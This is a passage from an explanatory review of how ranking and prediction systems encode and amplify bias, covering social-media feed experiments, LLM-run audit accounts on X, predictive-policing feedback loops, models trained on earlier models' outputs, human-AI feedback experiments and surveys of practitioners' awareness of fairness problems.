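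The same process could explain Meta's result, since its experiment only switched the algorithm off. But the evidence for this process is thinner than for the change in attitudes. Only about 550 of the people who started on the chronological feed shared their account names, and the 3.7-point difference in following conservative accounts amounts to roughly ten people. Adjusting for age, education, race and other recorded characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but users who choose a chronological feed may also differ from others in ways the researchers didn't measure, such as wanting more control, and may respond differently to the same posts.

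Nobody has yet tested the effect of switching the algorithm on for Facebook or Instagram users, so Meta's null result could also mean that its feeds had less political effect than X's. Experiments in which people stopped using the platforms altogether give some support to the idea that the algorithm's influence persists after it is switched off. Leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Leaving Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election appeared to reduce support for Trump, although that effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

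### Re-ranking by other values

In a study published in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder X's algorithmic feed, moving posts that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes up for some people and down for others. Seeing more of these posts increased affective polarisation, and seeing fewer reduced it. After ten days, the effect was about 2 degrees on a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 to 100. Because the researchers changed the position of one kind of post, the result is much easier to interpret than a comparison of two existing feeds, which differ in many ways.

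Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tried five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit. They chose three through a competition and two themselves, and assigned 9,386 Americans to one of the five or to the platforms' usual feeds. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election. The alternatives were:

- moving up posts and comments that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned;
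- doing the same while moving down insults, moral outrage and similar content;
- replacing political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans;
- replacing political posts with ones that a language model expected average supporters of both parties to value;
- adding news from 95 credible sources with varied political leanings.

Taken together, the five rankings reduced the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees. American affective polarisation has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of that rise. The effect is still small, at 0.027 standard deviations on the researchers' main index, and part of it came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. Only the news ranking and the ranking that moved insults down had statistically significant effects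 on their own.

Stray and colleagues chose ten main outcomes in advance. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40 per cent, and the polarisation result was only just significant. That result is more convincing because the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction and the effect was close in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues had found. Stray and colleagues found no effect on support for political violence, empathy with the other party or knowledge of the news.

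The rankings reduced time spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. If X wants people to spend more time on the site, its own ranking was not the best way to do that, at least for these desktop users. Predicted reactions are a proxy for the company's interests as well as the user's.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly under the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Someone who opens Facebook to see friends may not want a feed that improves their view of the other party. The researchers replaced one set of values with another, and had to decide for the participants that less hostility was worth a slightly worse experience.

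Another approach is to let users choose which values their feeds promote. Farnaz Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested this in 2025 using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic human values, which includes tradition, achievement and concern for others' welfare. A program estimated how strongly each post expressed each value, and users set the weights. Each post's score was again a weighted sum, but of values instead of predicted reactions. The feeds people built differed substantially from their engagement-ranked feeds. The experiments tested whether people could get a feed that reflected their chosen values, and did not measure later changes in their political attitudes.

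*Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, which lets users of the social network Bluesky inspect and change how their feed works. MySky grew partly out of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

### Accounts run by language models

Experiments with volunteers are expensive, and researchers can't separate a volunteer's politics from years of past behaviour on the platform. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) created 1,120 accounts on X and had GPT-4o operate them. They wrote 14 personas, each with a political outlook, age, sex and home town, and assigned 80 accounts to each. For 24 days from election day in November 2024, the model read posts in both feeds and chose whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

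| Kind of post | Share of chronological feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

*Not statistically significant.

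Toxic posts had the largest percentage increase, at 39 per cent, but they were rare to begin with, so this adds about 1.5 toxic posts to every 100. The 14 per cent increase in political posts adds more than five.

X also influenced the chronological feed in this audit, because the model had chosen whom to follow from X's page of suggested accounts before the experiment. Right-leaning posts were more than twice as common as left-leaning ones in the chronological feeds. This may be because Trump had just won the election, but X's suggestions may also have leaned to the right. If they did, the amplification figures understate X's total effect because they leave out the effect of the suggestions.

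GPT-4o may also react to posts differently from a person with the same politics. Its instructions encouraged it to interact with at least one in every five posts, and all the accounts were new. The effects could therefore be larger or smaller for ordinary users, although their direction matches that found in studies of real people.

Morosini and colleagues also ran a matched test within each persona. They kept the model's instructions the same but gave some accounts a different age, a name suggesting a different sex or an internet address in a different place. Averaged over all personas, these changes had no significant effect after correction for the number of tests. Within individual personas, 26 of 252 comparisons were significant, about twice the number expected by chance. Age, sex or location may therefore affect X's feed in opposite ways for different kinds of user, which an average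 would hide. However, each group had only 20 accounts, and the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory.

### The owner, the users or the objective

Huszár and colleagues found that Twitter already favoured the right before Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024, and critics have suspected that X favours the right because he does, but the earlier finding means his politics can't be the whole explanation. Yet before Musk's purchase, many conservative users felt that Twitter was restricting their reach under its then chief executive Jack Dorsey, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*.

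Efstratiou and colleagues used data collected by Milli and colleagues to compare the chronological and algorithmic feeds of 188 left-leaning and 188 right-leaning participants with similar backgrounds. Elon Musk's account appeared in 94 of the 376 participants' chronological feeds and 179 of their algorithmic feeds. News organisations such as the *New York Times* and the Associated Press lost the most visibility in the algorithmic feeds. Right-leaning accounts generally became more visible and left-leaning ones less visible, whatever the participant's politics.

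The researchers then examined which features of an account predicted its gain, using 2,667 accounts that at least three participants followed. Accounts gained if they posted more "agitating" tweets, which stir up controversy, and gained most if Musk had replied to or reposted them. With these and other features held constant, right-leaning accounts had no advantage over neutral ones. On average, 30 per cent of a right-leaning account's tweets were agitating, compared with 22 per cent for a left-leaning account and 12 per cent for a neutral one. Efstratiou and colleagues conclude that right-leaning accounts probably gained because of their behaviour rather than their politics.

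This is fairly good evidence against a simple bonus for right-leaning accounts, but it doesn't rule out an influence from Musk, the platform's owner. He had interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as an even spread would give, and with 28 of the left-leaning ones, about half as many. If the algorithm promotes accounts he interacts with, his politics can affect the feed that way, and controlling for his interactions removes this effect from the estimate. Even after all the adjustments, left-leaning accounts lost exposure compared with neutral ones. The analysis is also correlational, so Musk may have replied to accounts that were already doing well.

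Participants on the same political side had more accounts in common in their chronological feeds than in their algorithmic ones, so political sorting came more from whom people followed than from ranking. But personal taste can't easily explain why Morosini and colleagues' left-leaning and right-leaning personas received almost the same increase in right-leaning posts. If users' behaviour caused that increase, the cause is more likely to be the reactions of users in general, which the model learns to predict.

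In Gauthier and colleagues' data, posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as posts in the chronological one. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that the algorithm promotes engaging political posts, which in this setting were more conservative. If he is right, the same algorithm could favour the left in a country where left-wing activists provoke the most reactions. This prediction can be tested, but Gauthier and colleagues' experiment covered only the United States.

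The engagement explanation fits the most evidence, including the tilt before Musk's ownership, the losses of news organisations and the gains of agitating accounts. It doesn't explain everything, because an owner can choose the weights, decide what counts as engagement and attract or drive away particular users. Gauthier and colleagues say their results depend on the preferences of the platform's owner.

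Reading the code can settle only part of this. The 2023 release contained markers for Democratic and Republican users and for tweets by Musk, which Efstratiou and colleagues think were probably there for testing. A search for such markers would miss a tilt that the prediction model had learned from users' reactions. Morosini and colleagues point out that outsiders can't check what published code does without the trained model and the data it uses. X's August 2026 release included more of the prediction model and code for training it, with synthetic data for experiments. The experiments on real users described here don't cover that version of the feed, because the latest ended in February 2025.

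## Feedback loops through data and through people

Most of the studies so far measure a single pass, comparing the data that go into a system with the scores or pictures that come out. In a feedback loop, the outputs also affect what the system learns next. They may change the data directly, as when a police patrol produces new crime records, or change the people whose choices later become data. A slight preference could grow, stay the same or shrink with each round.

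### Crime records that follow the patrols

Police forces use predictive policing programs to forecast where crime will occur and decide where to patrol. PredPol, one of the best known, divides a city into squares 500 feet across and flags the riskiest ones for each shift. It adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks, which Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, write as

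predicted rate = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's long-term rate and each tᵢ is the time of a past crime recorded there. Every recorded crime raises the forecast, with θ setting the overall size of the effect and ω setting how quickly it fades. The formula includes neither residents' race nor crimes that never reached the police files.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016, reproduced in the AI Incident Database), Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published method on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated where people actually used drugs by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city and similar for each racial group. But drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of mostly poor and non-white neighbourhoods as elsewhere. If Oakland police had followed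 the program's forecasts every day in 2011, their patrols would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people.

So far this is encoding, since the program repeated a pattern in the records. To simulate a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would raise recorded crime in a flagged square by 20 per cent, and fed the extra crimes back into the program. Its forecasts for those squares then rose more, relative to the rest of the city, than they did without the extra crimes.

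PredPol did not forecast drug crime in practice, and people don't always take drugs where they live. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human-rights statistics group HRDAG, Lum replies that drug crime was useful because health surveys measure it independently, and that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. Lum adds that the loop would arise even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. That is true, but the loop depends on the 20 per cent, which was an assumption. The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use predictions PredPol had given to police, and that few independent reviews exist because the companies have not released their raw data.

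### Two districts, month by month

Suppose that two districts, East and West, have the same amount of crime, but past patrols have left 60 records for East and 40 for West. Each month the police send out 100 patrols, and one patrol in five records a crime. The result depends on how the police use the records:

| | Patrols shared in proportion to records (East–West) | All patrols sent to the district with more records (East–West) |
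|---|---|---|
| Start | 60–40 | 60–40 |
| Month 1 | 72–48 | 80–40 |
| Month 2 | 84–56 | 100–40 |
| Month 3 | 96–64 | 120–40 |

Under the first rule, East keeps 60 per cent of the records indefinitely. The loop preserves the old disparity without amplifying it, and more data never corrects it. Under the second rule, East's share reaches 75 per cent in three months, for the same reason that a classifier exaggerates imbalances in its data when it always picks the more likely label. PredPol is closer to the second rule because it flags a limited number of top-ranked squares.

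*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Chapman and colleagues that shows this feedback loop in PredPol itself. The program developed clear hotspots within 48 simulated days even when crime was random and evenly spread, but none formed when the researchers removed the feedback.

Ensign and colleagues modelled the long-run effect of sending patrols to neighbourhoods in proportion to their recorded crime. Each day, a single officer visits one of two neighbourhoods. The officer chooses by drawing a ball from an urn, red for one neighbourhood and black for the other, and then puts it back. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. When both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the final split of patrols depends on the starting records and on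 luck. If each neighbourhood starts with one ball, every split from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely.

When the rates differ even slightly, one neighbourhood eventually gets all the patrols. If an officer has a 10 per cent chance of discovering a crime in the first neighbourhood and 11 per cent in the second, an accurate system would send 52 per cent of patrols to the second. In the urn, each visit there adds slightly more balls on average, which brings more visits, and the share does not settle until it reaches 100 per cent.

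This can take a very long time, however. With these rates, the second neighbourhood's records grow roughly as the first's raised to the power 1.1 (11 ÷ 10). If the two start equal, the second will have twice as many only after the first's have grown about a thousandfold (2¹⁰). It happens faster if the gap in crime rates is larger or if old records drop out of the data. Ensign and colleagues studied two Oakland districts with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. When they let old records gradually disappear, they found that nearly all patrols went to the first district within 1,000 days, although its correct share was 57 per cent.

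Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they are recorded whether or not an officer is present. If the model gives equal weight to residents' reports and officers' discoveries, the paper's formula gives the first Oakland district 60 per cent of patrols, only three percentage points too high. This result assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the true rate. It also applies to the urn model, not to PredPol, whose forecasts still appeared prone to runaway feedback in the researchers' simulations with reported crimes.

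### Discounting what patrols find

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data by discarding some of the crimes that officers discover, including a larger share where patrols are frequent. Suppose East gets 90 patrols and West gets 10, and one patrol in five again records a crime. East then has 18 new records and West has 2, although crime is equally common in both. The police drop each of East's records with a probability of 90 per cent and each of West's with a probability of 10 per cent. On average, 1.8 records remain for each district.

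The police could instead keep every record and give it less weight where patrols are frequent, as survey statisticians do with groups they have oversampled. Either way, they can filter the data without changing the program, and reports from residents go in unfiltered. In simulations with this correction, the urn settled at the right split, and PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around it.

The correction can't help if residents of some districts are less willing to call the police. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation by Akpinar and colleagues, based on Bogotá, in which districts where victims reported a smaller share of crimes got fewer predicted hotspots, regardless of how much crime they had. The correction also assumes that patrols should be proportional to crime. Someone who regards frequent patrols as a burden, or thinks violence deserves more attention than drug possession, could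 reject that standard.

### Evidence from working police forces

The main field experiment found no sign that PredPol's method changed the racial make-up of arrests. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used data from three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers were randomly given either the algorithm's or a human analyst's map of 20 squares to patrol. Black, Latino and white people made up similar shares of arrests on both kinds of day. Inside the flagged squares, arrests were about twice as common on the algorithm's days, but so was crime, and there were no more arrests per crime.

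The experiment could still have missed a feedback loop. The algorithm and the analysts took turns in the same divisions, so the analysts could also use any records that the algorithm's patrols added. Any loop was probably weak, because the algorithm's inputs were burglaries and vehicle crimes, which police usually learn about from victims. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted for a system that uses arrests or offences that police have discretion to pursue.

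Similar arrest shares also don't mean that police patrol different groups equally. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, PredPol's founders ran the Los Angeles study, and a team led by one of them also studied Indianapolis. The team found that if police had used the software there, Latino residents would have received 2 to 4 times as much patrolling as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much.

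*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri 2021) provides more direct evidence on whether patrols change crime records. In November 2019, an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people added home and business burglaries to the crimes that PredPol used, which changed the map squares it flagged. PredPol kept calculating the old set of squares but didn't send them to officers. Jabri could therefore compare squares that officers were told to patrol with squares of similar risk that they would have been told to patrol under the old list of crimes.

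Flagging a square reduced serious property and violent crime there by nearly 30 per cent. These crimes were among PredPol's inputs, so patrols lowered later forecasts for the same square, the opposite of a runaway loop. Calls about gunshots, also an input, increased. Traffic incidents, which police mostly discover themselves, also increased, though this result is less certain. They were not an input, so their increase could not affect PredPol's forecasts, but Lum and Isaac had assumed the same effect for drug crime. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes a program uses as inputs.

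Jabri also found that the patrols widened racial disparities in arrests. In and around the flagged squares, arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, while arrests of Black people did not. The data did not include officers' movements, so the study measures the effect of flagging a square, whether or not officers patrolled it.

Simulations with more realistic data also produce a less uniform loop than the urn model. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, using the city's crime records from 2018 and 2019. PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios when it used all crimes. Bias sometimes shrank for a while as the pattern of reported crime changed.

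They also compared PredPol with "hot spots policing", an older method in which police simply map where recent crimes were concentrated. Earlier studies lacked this baseline. On average, PredPol was more accurate and spread patrols more fairly. But the distribution of its patrols relative to crime became more unequal over time in every scenario. With hot-spot maps, this happened in three-quarters of scenarios when the maps used recent crimes and in three-eighths when they used a longer history. Which method looks fairer could therefore depend on how long the simulation runs. The simulation treats recorded crime as all crime, and it leaves out the deterrent effect that Jabri measured.

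### Models that learn from earlier models

Feedback loops also arise outside policing, when a program's outputs become its training data. Suppose a website offers to tag people's photographs automatically. Some users accept the tags and post the tagged photographs, which the developer later collects to train the next version. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) studied when this makes a bias grow.

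One example starts with a training set of pictures of female health workers. Two-thirds are nurses and one-third are doctors, but nothing visible distinguishes them. The most accurate model labels every new picture "nurse". If the next training set contains equal numbers of old and new pictures, 83 per cent of its labels are "nurse". A model that randomly labels two-thirds of the new pictures "nurse" makes more mistakes but keeps the proportion at 67 per cent.

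Taori and Hashimoto call a training method "uniformly faithful" if its models' outputs stay within some distance δ of the training data on the chosen measure of bias. If people label m new examples in each round and the latest model labels k, then

total amplification ≤ δ × (m + k) ÷ m

In the long run, a share r = k ÷ (m + k) of the data carries the model's excess bias, b, and the rest carries none, so the data's excess bias is r × b. Training adds at most δ to that. The largest possible b therefore satisfies b = r × b + δ, which gives the formula b = δ ÷ (1 − r). If δ is 2 percentage points and models supply 80 per cent of new labels, the bias can never grow by more than 10 points. With no new human labels, there is no limit. The result also requires that δ does not increase as the dataset grows.

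In experiments, the outcome depended heavily on δ. Dogs made up 50 per cent of one collection of small images, and the first model's predictions closely matched that share. After about 90 rounds in which models supplied 80 per cent of the new labels, the share of dogs in the model's predictions had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Its accuracy had also improved, because the training set had grown.

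The result was much worse for imSitu, the collection that includes the cooking photographs. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities in which women made up 70 per cent of the people. The first model labelled 90 per cent as women, so δ was about 20 points and the formula allowed an increase of up to 100 points, which is no limit. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97 per cent. In activities with a majority of men, the share labelled as men also rose. However, 20 points of the 27-point increase for women were already present in the first model, before any feedback.

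Feedback doesn't always make a model's outputs more harmful. In a test with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, 23 per cent of the original human-written sentence endings were toxic, compared with 14.5 per cent of the first model's. When later models always searched for the most probable wording, toxicity fell to 11.5 per cent, but the text became more repetitive, and the average number of quotation marks rose from 2.5 to 5.7. When the models picked words partly at random, toxicity did not change and the average number of quotation marks rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

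Training the models much longer, until they overfitted their data, also brought the outputs closer to the original pattern. But these models wrote less coherently and repeated more of their training text word for word. A developer who wants a stable bias may have to accept worse writing or, in the case of the nurses and doctors, more mistakes.

In these experiments, all of the model's outputs enter the next training set. In practice, people delete or correct some before posting. That could slow the loop, or speed it up if people prefer the stereotypical results.

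### Pictures of a "person"

Feedback loops can also run through users' beliefs. For *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (2022), Vlasceanu and Amodio searched Google Images for "person" in the main language of each of 37 countries and counted the men and women among the first 100 results. They repeated the search three months later in 52 countries. Both times, the proportion of men was higher in countries with greater gender inequality, as measured by a World Economic Forum index. Men made up about 90 per cent of the people shown in Hungary and Turkey, about half in Iceland and Finland, and about 30 per cent in Belgium.

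The correlation was 0.47 in the first round and 0.50 in the second, so inequality accounted for up to a quarter of the variation between countries. This is evidence that search results encode something about the society, but not that they amplify it, because an inequality index based on pay, schooling, health and political power cannot be used to work out how many men a search for "person" should return.

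Vlasceanu and Amodio then tested the other half of the loop, whether image search results influence people's judgments, on 130 Americans. They chose four jobs that few people know, such as peruker (a wigmaker), and showed participants what looked like image search results for each. For some jobs, 90 per cent of the people pictured were men, and for others half were. Afterwards, participants judged a woman more likely than a man to have the job 31 per cent of the time for the male-dominated sets and 58 per cent of the time for the balanced ones. When choosing between a male and a female applicant for each job, they also chose the woman more often after seeing balanced sets.

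Before seeing any pictures, participants assumed that most people in these jobs were men. The male-dominated sets did not significantly strengthen that assumption, so most of the difference came from the balanced sets weakening it. In a second experiment, with 137 people, the male-dominated sets did strengthen it, and sets with 70 per cent women reversed it. Participants made only hypothetical hiring choices, just after seeing the pictures, for jobs they knew almost nothing about. The pictures may have less influence on an employer who has met hundreds of nurses.

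### Images compared with text, opinion and the census

In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues covered many more kinds of people and used explicit baselines. They collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and paid people to judge the sex of each face. Scores ranged from −1 (all faces female) to 1 (all male), with 0 meaning an even split.

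The images skewed more towards men than all three baselines, but by different amounts. Across the 2,986 categories that could also be measured in text, the average score was 0.14 for images and 0.03 for Google News articles, a difference of 0.11. The images scored only 0.025 higher than people's ratings of which sex they associated with each category. For 685 occupations in official American employment figures, the images averaged 0.15 and the actual workforce 0.08, equivalent to 57.5 and 54 per cent men, with every occupation counting equally.

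The employment comparison is the easiest to interpret, because both sides count men and women. The text score measures how closely a category's name is associated with words such as "he" and "she", and the researchers rescaled it to run from −1 to 1. Other ways of rescaling gave the same result. Text can also omit a person's sex, as in "the doctor administered the test", whereas a photograph rarely can.

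To find out whether the pictures affect beliefs, Guilbeault and colleagues asked 423 Americans to look up occupations on Google Images or Google News, or unrelated things such as apples. Everyone then rated which sex they associated with each occupation. On a scale from 0 to 1, associations were 0.06 stronger in the group that searched for images of occupations than in the other two groups, which did not differ from each other. The occupation "model" received an average score of −0.32 from people who had read about it and −0.62 from people who had looked at pictures of it.

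Participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair men with science and women with the arts. Three days later, only the image group still showed significantly more bias than the group that had searched for unrelated things. The researchers call this result suggestive, partly because psychologists disagree about the test's reliability.

### From 53 per cent to 61 per cent

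*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports the most complete experiment on a feedback loop through people. Fifty people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the groups were more sad, but participants answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. Most of this excess came from the first quarter of the task, so participants largely corrected it with practice.

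Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on the 5,000 answers. When it judged new groups of faces, again half of them sad, it answered "sad" 65 per cent of the time. To find out why, they trained it on other sets of labels:

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Network's "sad" answers above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 1 point |
| Correct, except for 3% switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 points |
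| Participants' answers | 63% | 15 points |
| Random, with slightly more "sad" than "happy" | 50% | 50 points |

The last three sets had the same 3-point excess of "sad" labels. The network reproduced the excess when the other labels were reliable and output "sad" every time when those labels were random. Much of the amplification therefore came from inconsistency in the participants' answers, as the likelier-label mechanism would predict.

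In the last stage, 50 new people did the task alone and answered "sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. They then judged another 300 groups, each time giving their own answer before seeing the network's and having the chance to change theirs. Glickman and Sharot counted only the first answers, so they measured what people had learned rather than whether people copied the network. The share of these answers that were "sad" rose from 50.7 per cent in the first of six blocks to 61.4 per cent in the last.

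A parallel chain without a network produced no such increase. Fifty people saw the original participants' answers and then answered "sad" 54.8 per cent of the time, about the same as the people they had learned from. Another group saw the answers of those 50, and its judgements did not change significantly. This group had a weaker bias to learn than the people who saw the network's answers, since the network had answered "sad" 65 per cent of the time. People also paid less attention to each other than to the network, changing their answer in 11 per cent of disagreements with another person and 33 per cent with the network.

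Glickman and Sharot switched the labels to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of their apparent source. Among people who saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, the share of "sad" responses rose from 50.5 to 55.3 per cent. Among those who saw human answers but believed they came from an AI, it rose from 49.0 to 54.6 per cent. Both the stronger bias in the network's answers and people's trust in AI therefore contributed, but neither alone produced the full 61 per cent.

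### Accurate systems and unnoticed influence

People can learn accuracy from a system in the same way. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. They worked with three simple programs: one was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points on average, and one made random errors. With the correct program, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With the biased one, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. When other groups each worked with a single program for longer, the improvement grew to about 3.6 points and the induced bias to about 5.

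Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much each program had influenced them. On average, they rated the correct program's influence about a point higher than the biased program's. To measure actual influence, Glickman and Sharot put the increase in bias under the biased program and the gain in accuracy under the correct program on a common scale. The two did not differ significantly. Participants had therefore underestimated the biased program's influence, at least relative to the correct program's. This conclusion depends partly on whether a change in bias and a change in accuracy are comparable, and on whether participants understood "influence" as the researchers did.

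In a last experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager. White men appeared in 85 per cent of the results, far above their share of the profession in the United States or Britain. Fifty people repeatedly saw three of these pictures for a second and a half. Before and after seeing them, they picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from sets of six faces, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups. They chose the white man 32 per cent of the time before and 38 per cent after. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28 to 27 per cent.

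The participants already chose white men about twice as often as chance would predict, and the pictures strengthened that tendency. The effect may not last, since Glickman and Sharot tested people right after they saw the pictures and say its duration is unknown.

### The parts nobody has observed

None of these studies follows a complete loop outside a laboratory or simulation. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) lists the data needed for each round: what the system recommended, how people reacted, and how the developer retrained the system on those reactions. Jabri had the recommendations and later crime records but not the patrols' movements. On X, people followed accounts the algorithm had shown them, which changed their later feeds, but Gauthier and colleagues did not track how X retrained its algorithm on those choices.

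For image search, researchers have measured what Google shows and how pictures affect beliefs. They have not shown that people who absorb a stereotype from search results go on to publish or click on more stereotypical pictures, or that this changes later results. Guilbeault and colleagues suggest that bloggers' choices and audiences' preferences contribute to the bias in the images, which would make a feedback loop possible. Other influences could break the loop, such as a search company deliberately changing its rankings or more women entering a profession.

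Even in the experiment with faces, Glickman and Sharot did not begin a second round by training a new network on the answers of the people who had reached 61 per cent. Such a network might have started from a larger bias than the first one did, but the result would also have depended on how consistent those answers were.

A second round would also test an assumption behind Taori and Hashimoto's limit. In their formula, new human labels constrain the bias because people keep labelling as they did before any model existed. But Glickman and Sharot found that people's judgements move towards a biased model's answers. If the people who supply new labels also use the model, their labels would shift in the same direction and constrain the bias less than the formula assumes.

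## What builders, operators and users knew

Researchers have measured the outputs of automated systems far more often than what anyone knew about them. When they call a bias hidden or unnoticed, they are usually making an assumption.

People can fail to notice a system's values in several ways. A Facebook user may not know that a program selects posts and may believe the feed shows everything their friends have written. An employer may know that software screens applicants but not that it favours people who resemble the current staff. Someone may know what a system favours but not realise that it has changed their opinion. These gaps need different remedies, because a notice that an algorithm ranks the feed doesn't tell users what it favours, and knowing what it favours may not stop it from changing their opinions.

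### Builders who suspected a problem

Builders know that their systems rank people or content, but they may not know what the systems favour. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people on machine-learning teams at 10 major companies and surveyed 267 people across the industry. Of the roughly 170 respondents asked, 49 per cent said their team had found a possible fairness problem in its products. Among the rest, 80 per cent suspected undetected problems, which leaves about one in ten who had neither found nor suspected any.

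A team can vaguely suspect a problem without knowing which people its product treats badly. Interviewees often learned of serious problems from customers or the press, although their teams looked for security risks in advance. An engineer who worked on image classification said that a team finds out "if someone raises hell online".

The survey probably overstates how alert the industry was. Holstein and colleagues sought out interviewees whose products had already received bad press, and the survey spread through contacts and online forums, where people already interested in fairness were more likely to answer.

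Interest in the subject has grown since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness as relevant to their work until researchers asked about it. In later studies, participants could usually explain why it mattered, and more of them worked at companies with written policies and regular tests. This change may partly reflect who was recruited for each study, but Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

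Deng and colleagues define awareness as recognising that concepts such as fairness exist and matter. A developer can meet that definition without knowing what their own model favours. More than 120 of the studies found that even people assigned to work on such issues often lacked the expertise for it. Some tried to remove bias only by deleting the entry for sex, although proxies for sex remained in the data.

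Newer interview studies had similar findings. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners with projects in 23 countries. Some initially confused fairness with accuracy, and teams often put performance, deadlines and missing features ahead of fairness. The 22 practitioners interviewed for *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) found definitions of fairness hard to apply and lacked suitable tools.

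Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported. Of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Now that many companies have official policies on fairness, employees may be more willing to tell an interviewer that they care about it.

### Missing groups and missing questions

A builder acting in good faith can miss a large bias. Suppose a model is wrong about 5 per cent of 900 users from a majority group and 20 per cent of 100 users from a minority group. It makes 65 errors in 1,000 cases, an overall error rate of 6.5 per cent. A builder who doesn't know which users belong to which group can't tell from that rate that the model is less accurate for the minority.

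Many of the teams that Holstein and colleagues interviewed had demographic figures only for whole regions or organisations, if at all. School or district policies and privacy law typically prevent companies from collecting American pupils' details, and a school's overall figures can mislead if only its gifted pupils use the product. One team that built hiring software tried to guess applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but decided not to use the results, which a data scientist on the team called "buggy". Guessed demographics could also add bias to an audit.

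Teams also have trouble fixing errors that affect groups they know little about. An image-captioning system kept misidentifying celebrities from some countries. A developer said nobody on the team knew what those celebrities looked like, so they struggled to choose pictures that would correct the errors.

Demographic data help only if the builder breaks the results down far enough. Pymetrics tested its hiring models and tried to remove disparities from each one, but its overall figures looked reassuring even though Black applicants did much worse when applying for some positions.

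The manufacturer of the hospital software had the data to detect the racial gap that Obermeyer and colleagues found, since it was able to confirm the gap from its own records. Testing only the accuracy of the cost predictions would not have revealed the problem. The company needed to compare the scores with patients' health, and apparently nobody there had thought to do so.

### When not knowing is convenient

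A company can also benefit from not knowing about biases in its systems. In the survey by Holstein and colleagues, 36 per cent of respondents said their team did not prioritise fairness at all, and most interviewees said their employer generally didn't reward work on it. Deng and colleagues cite a study in which organisations told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful biases. Such instructions give employees a reason not to look for biases that nobody has complained about, because any they found would create extra work and need explaining.

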